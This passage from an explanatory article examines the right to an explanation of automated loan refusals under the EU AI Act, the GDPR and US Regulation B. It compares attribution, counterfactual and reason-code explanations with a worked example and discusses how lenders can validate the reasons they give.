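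Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. Annex III includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. A refused borrower could therefore use Article 86, but a customer whose payment a fraud model blocked generally could not. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR will often be the main source of the right when a loan refusal is fully automated, and Article 86 matters more when a loan officer decides with the help of a score.

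The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date. Six days before that date, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the high-risk obligations for some uses. These uses include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives their new starting date as 2 December 2027.

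However, Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)* (2026) describes the new dates as applying to Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On one reading, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since August 2026. On another, it has no practical effect until December 2027, because Chapter III determines which systems count as high-risk. A lender can avoid the dispute by being ready to answer requests now.

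Article 13 of the Act requires that organisations using a high-risk system be given enough information to interpret its output. This obligation has been postponed for credit models. Pathak writes that Article 13 has required high-risk systems to explain individual decisions on demand since 2 August 2026, which is wrong about the duty and, for credit models, about the date.

### Three explanations of one refused loan

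Suppose the applicant in the two-feature example missed four payments last year and spends 45 percent of his income on debt repayments. The ordinary customer missed none and spends 25 percent. The model estimates the applicant's risk at 0.90, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.55. The lender could send him any of the following statements.

| Type | Statement | What the lender must verify |
|---|---|---|
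| Ranked attribution | "Missed payments added 25 percentage points to your estimated risk, and debt added 15." | The comparison group is suitable, repeated runs agree, and the contributions account for the production score |
| Counterfactual | "We would have approved this application if you had missed no payments last year." | The model and all other lending rules accept the altered application |
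| Specific reasons | "You missed four payments last year. Debt repayments take 45 percent of your income." | These factors led to the refusal, and the wording matches what the model measured |

The ranked attribution explains the score but not the refusal. It would be the same if the lender's limit were 0.65, even though an ordinary level of debt would then have been enough for approval. It also depends on the comparison group. If everyone who narrowly passed had the same high debt as the applicant, debt would receive an attribution of zero, and a program might leave it out of the letter.

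The CFPB sets no minimum contribution for a principal reason, so whether debt counts as one is a matter of judgement. Lowering debt to the ordinary level would reduce the estimate to 0.60, which is a large improvement, but the lender would still refuse the application. A cautious lender would name both factors.

The lender can check the counterfactual by running the model on the altered record, which gives 0.50, enough for the model to approve him. But if the lender also had a rule against lending to anyone who spends over 40 percent of income on debt repayments, the statement would be false, and Regulation B would require the lender to name that rule. The statement is about the application he submitted and is not a promise of approval after a year without missed payments, because his circumstances and the model may change. In the United States, the counterfactual alone could leave out debt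 as a principal reason.

The specific reasons are the easiest to understand and the closest to what Regulation B requires. The lender must still select them reliably and describe them correctly. If the model counts accounts that were at least 30 days late in the past two years, "missed four payments last year" is the wrong description. The lender should also give enough detail for the applicant to spot an error in their record. For an EU applicant, the lender could combine the specific reasons with the tested counterfactual and a short description of how it uses the score.

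### Validating the selection of reasons

A lender can test its selection method by taking a random sample of past refusals and replacing the values of the factors named in each letter with values from people who narrowly passed, then doing the same for factors the letter left out. If replacing an unnamed factor lowers the estimated risk much more than replacing the named ones, the letter probably gave the wrong reasons.

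The lender needs to test combinations of factors as well as single factors, using realistic records where possible. Suppose a model returns 0.90 if missed payments, debt or both are high, and 0.50 if neither is. For an applicant with both high, lowering either one alone changes nothing, so testing one factor at a time would suggest that neither mattered. The Shapley values are 0.20 each, which correctly shows that both contributed.

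The sample must also be large enough. If the lender finds no wrong letters among 300, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, or about 1,000 wrong letters a year for a lender with 100,000 refusals. The lender should also rerun the selection with different random seeds. A change in order may not matter under Regulation B, but if the fourth and fifth factors swap places, a letter with four reasons will have a different fourth reason.

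### Whether an approximation can support a challenge

Leonelli argues that explanations from LIME and SHAP cannot support a genuine challenge to a decision because they only approximate the model. To contest a decision, a person must be able to examine the reasoning and object to a specific point in it. Leonelli considers an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases worse than none, because it gives a false impression of transparency.

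He also says, citing a 2017 article, that data-protection rights offer weak guarantees because they do not require explanations to be faithful to the model. The 2025 judgment weakens this point, since the CJEU now requires companies to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied.

The CFPB was more permissive in its circular and examinations. It expected lenders to show that the reasons they got from post-hoc methods were accurate, but it did not ban those methods. On this view, an approximation can be good enough if the lender has validated it for the purpose.

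Which view is right depends on what the applicant wants to challenge. If the four missed payments are a recording error, he only needs to know that missed payments counted against him. He can then ask the lender to correct the record and rerun the model, which outputs 0.50 and leads to an approval. He uses the approximation only to find the error, because the corrected result comes from the model itself. Similarly, if a letter accurately names his profession as a reason, he can argue that the lender should not consider his profession.

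Leonelli's objection is much stronger when the applicant wants to challenge the model's general rule. In the two-feature example, high debt raises the estimate only for people who have missed payments. An applicant might consider that rule unfair, but Shapley values of 0.25 and 0.15 do not reveal it. He would need to see the rule or a much fuller description of how the model behaves. A short list of reasons also cannot show that the model ignored a factor such as ethnicity, because that factor may have had a smaller effect than those listed or acted through other data.

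An applicant may also suspect that the explanation is false. CK had reason to, because she was refused despite a favourable description of her credit, but she could not find out what the company had actually done. An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose her data, the formula, the values assigned to her and a list of scores from the surrounding year, so that she could check the result. Some of this information could reveal trade secrets or other people's data, so the CJEU left authorities and courts to decide what she may see.
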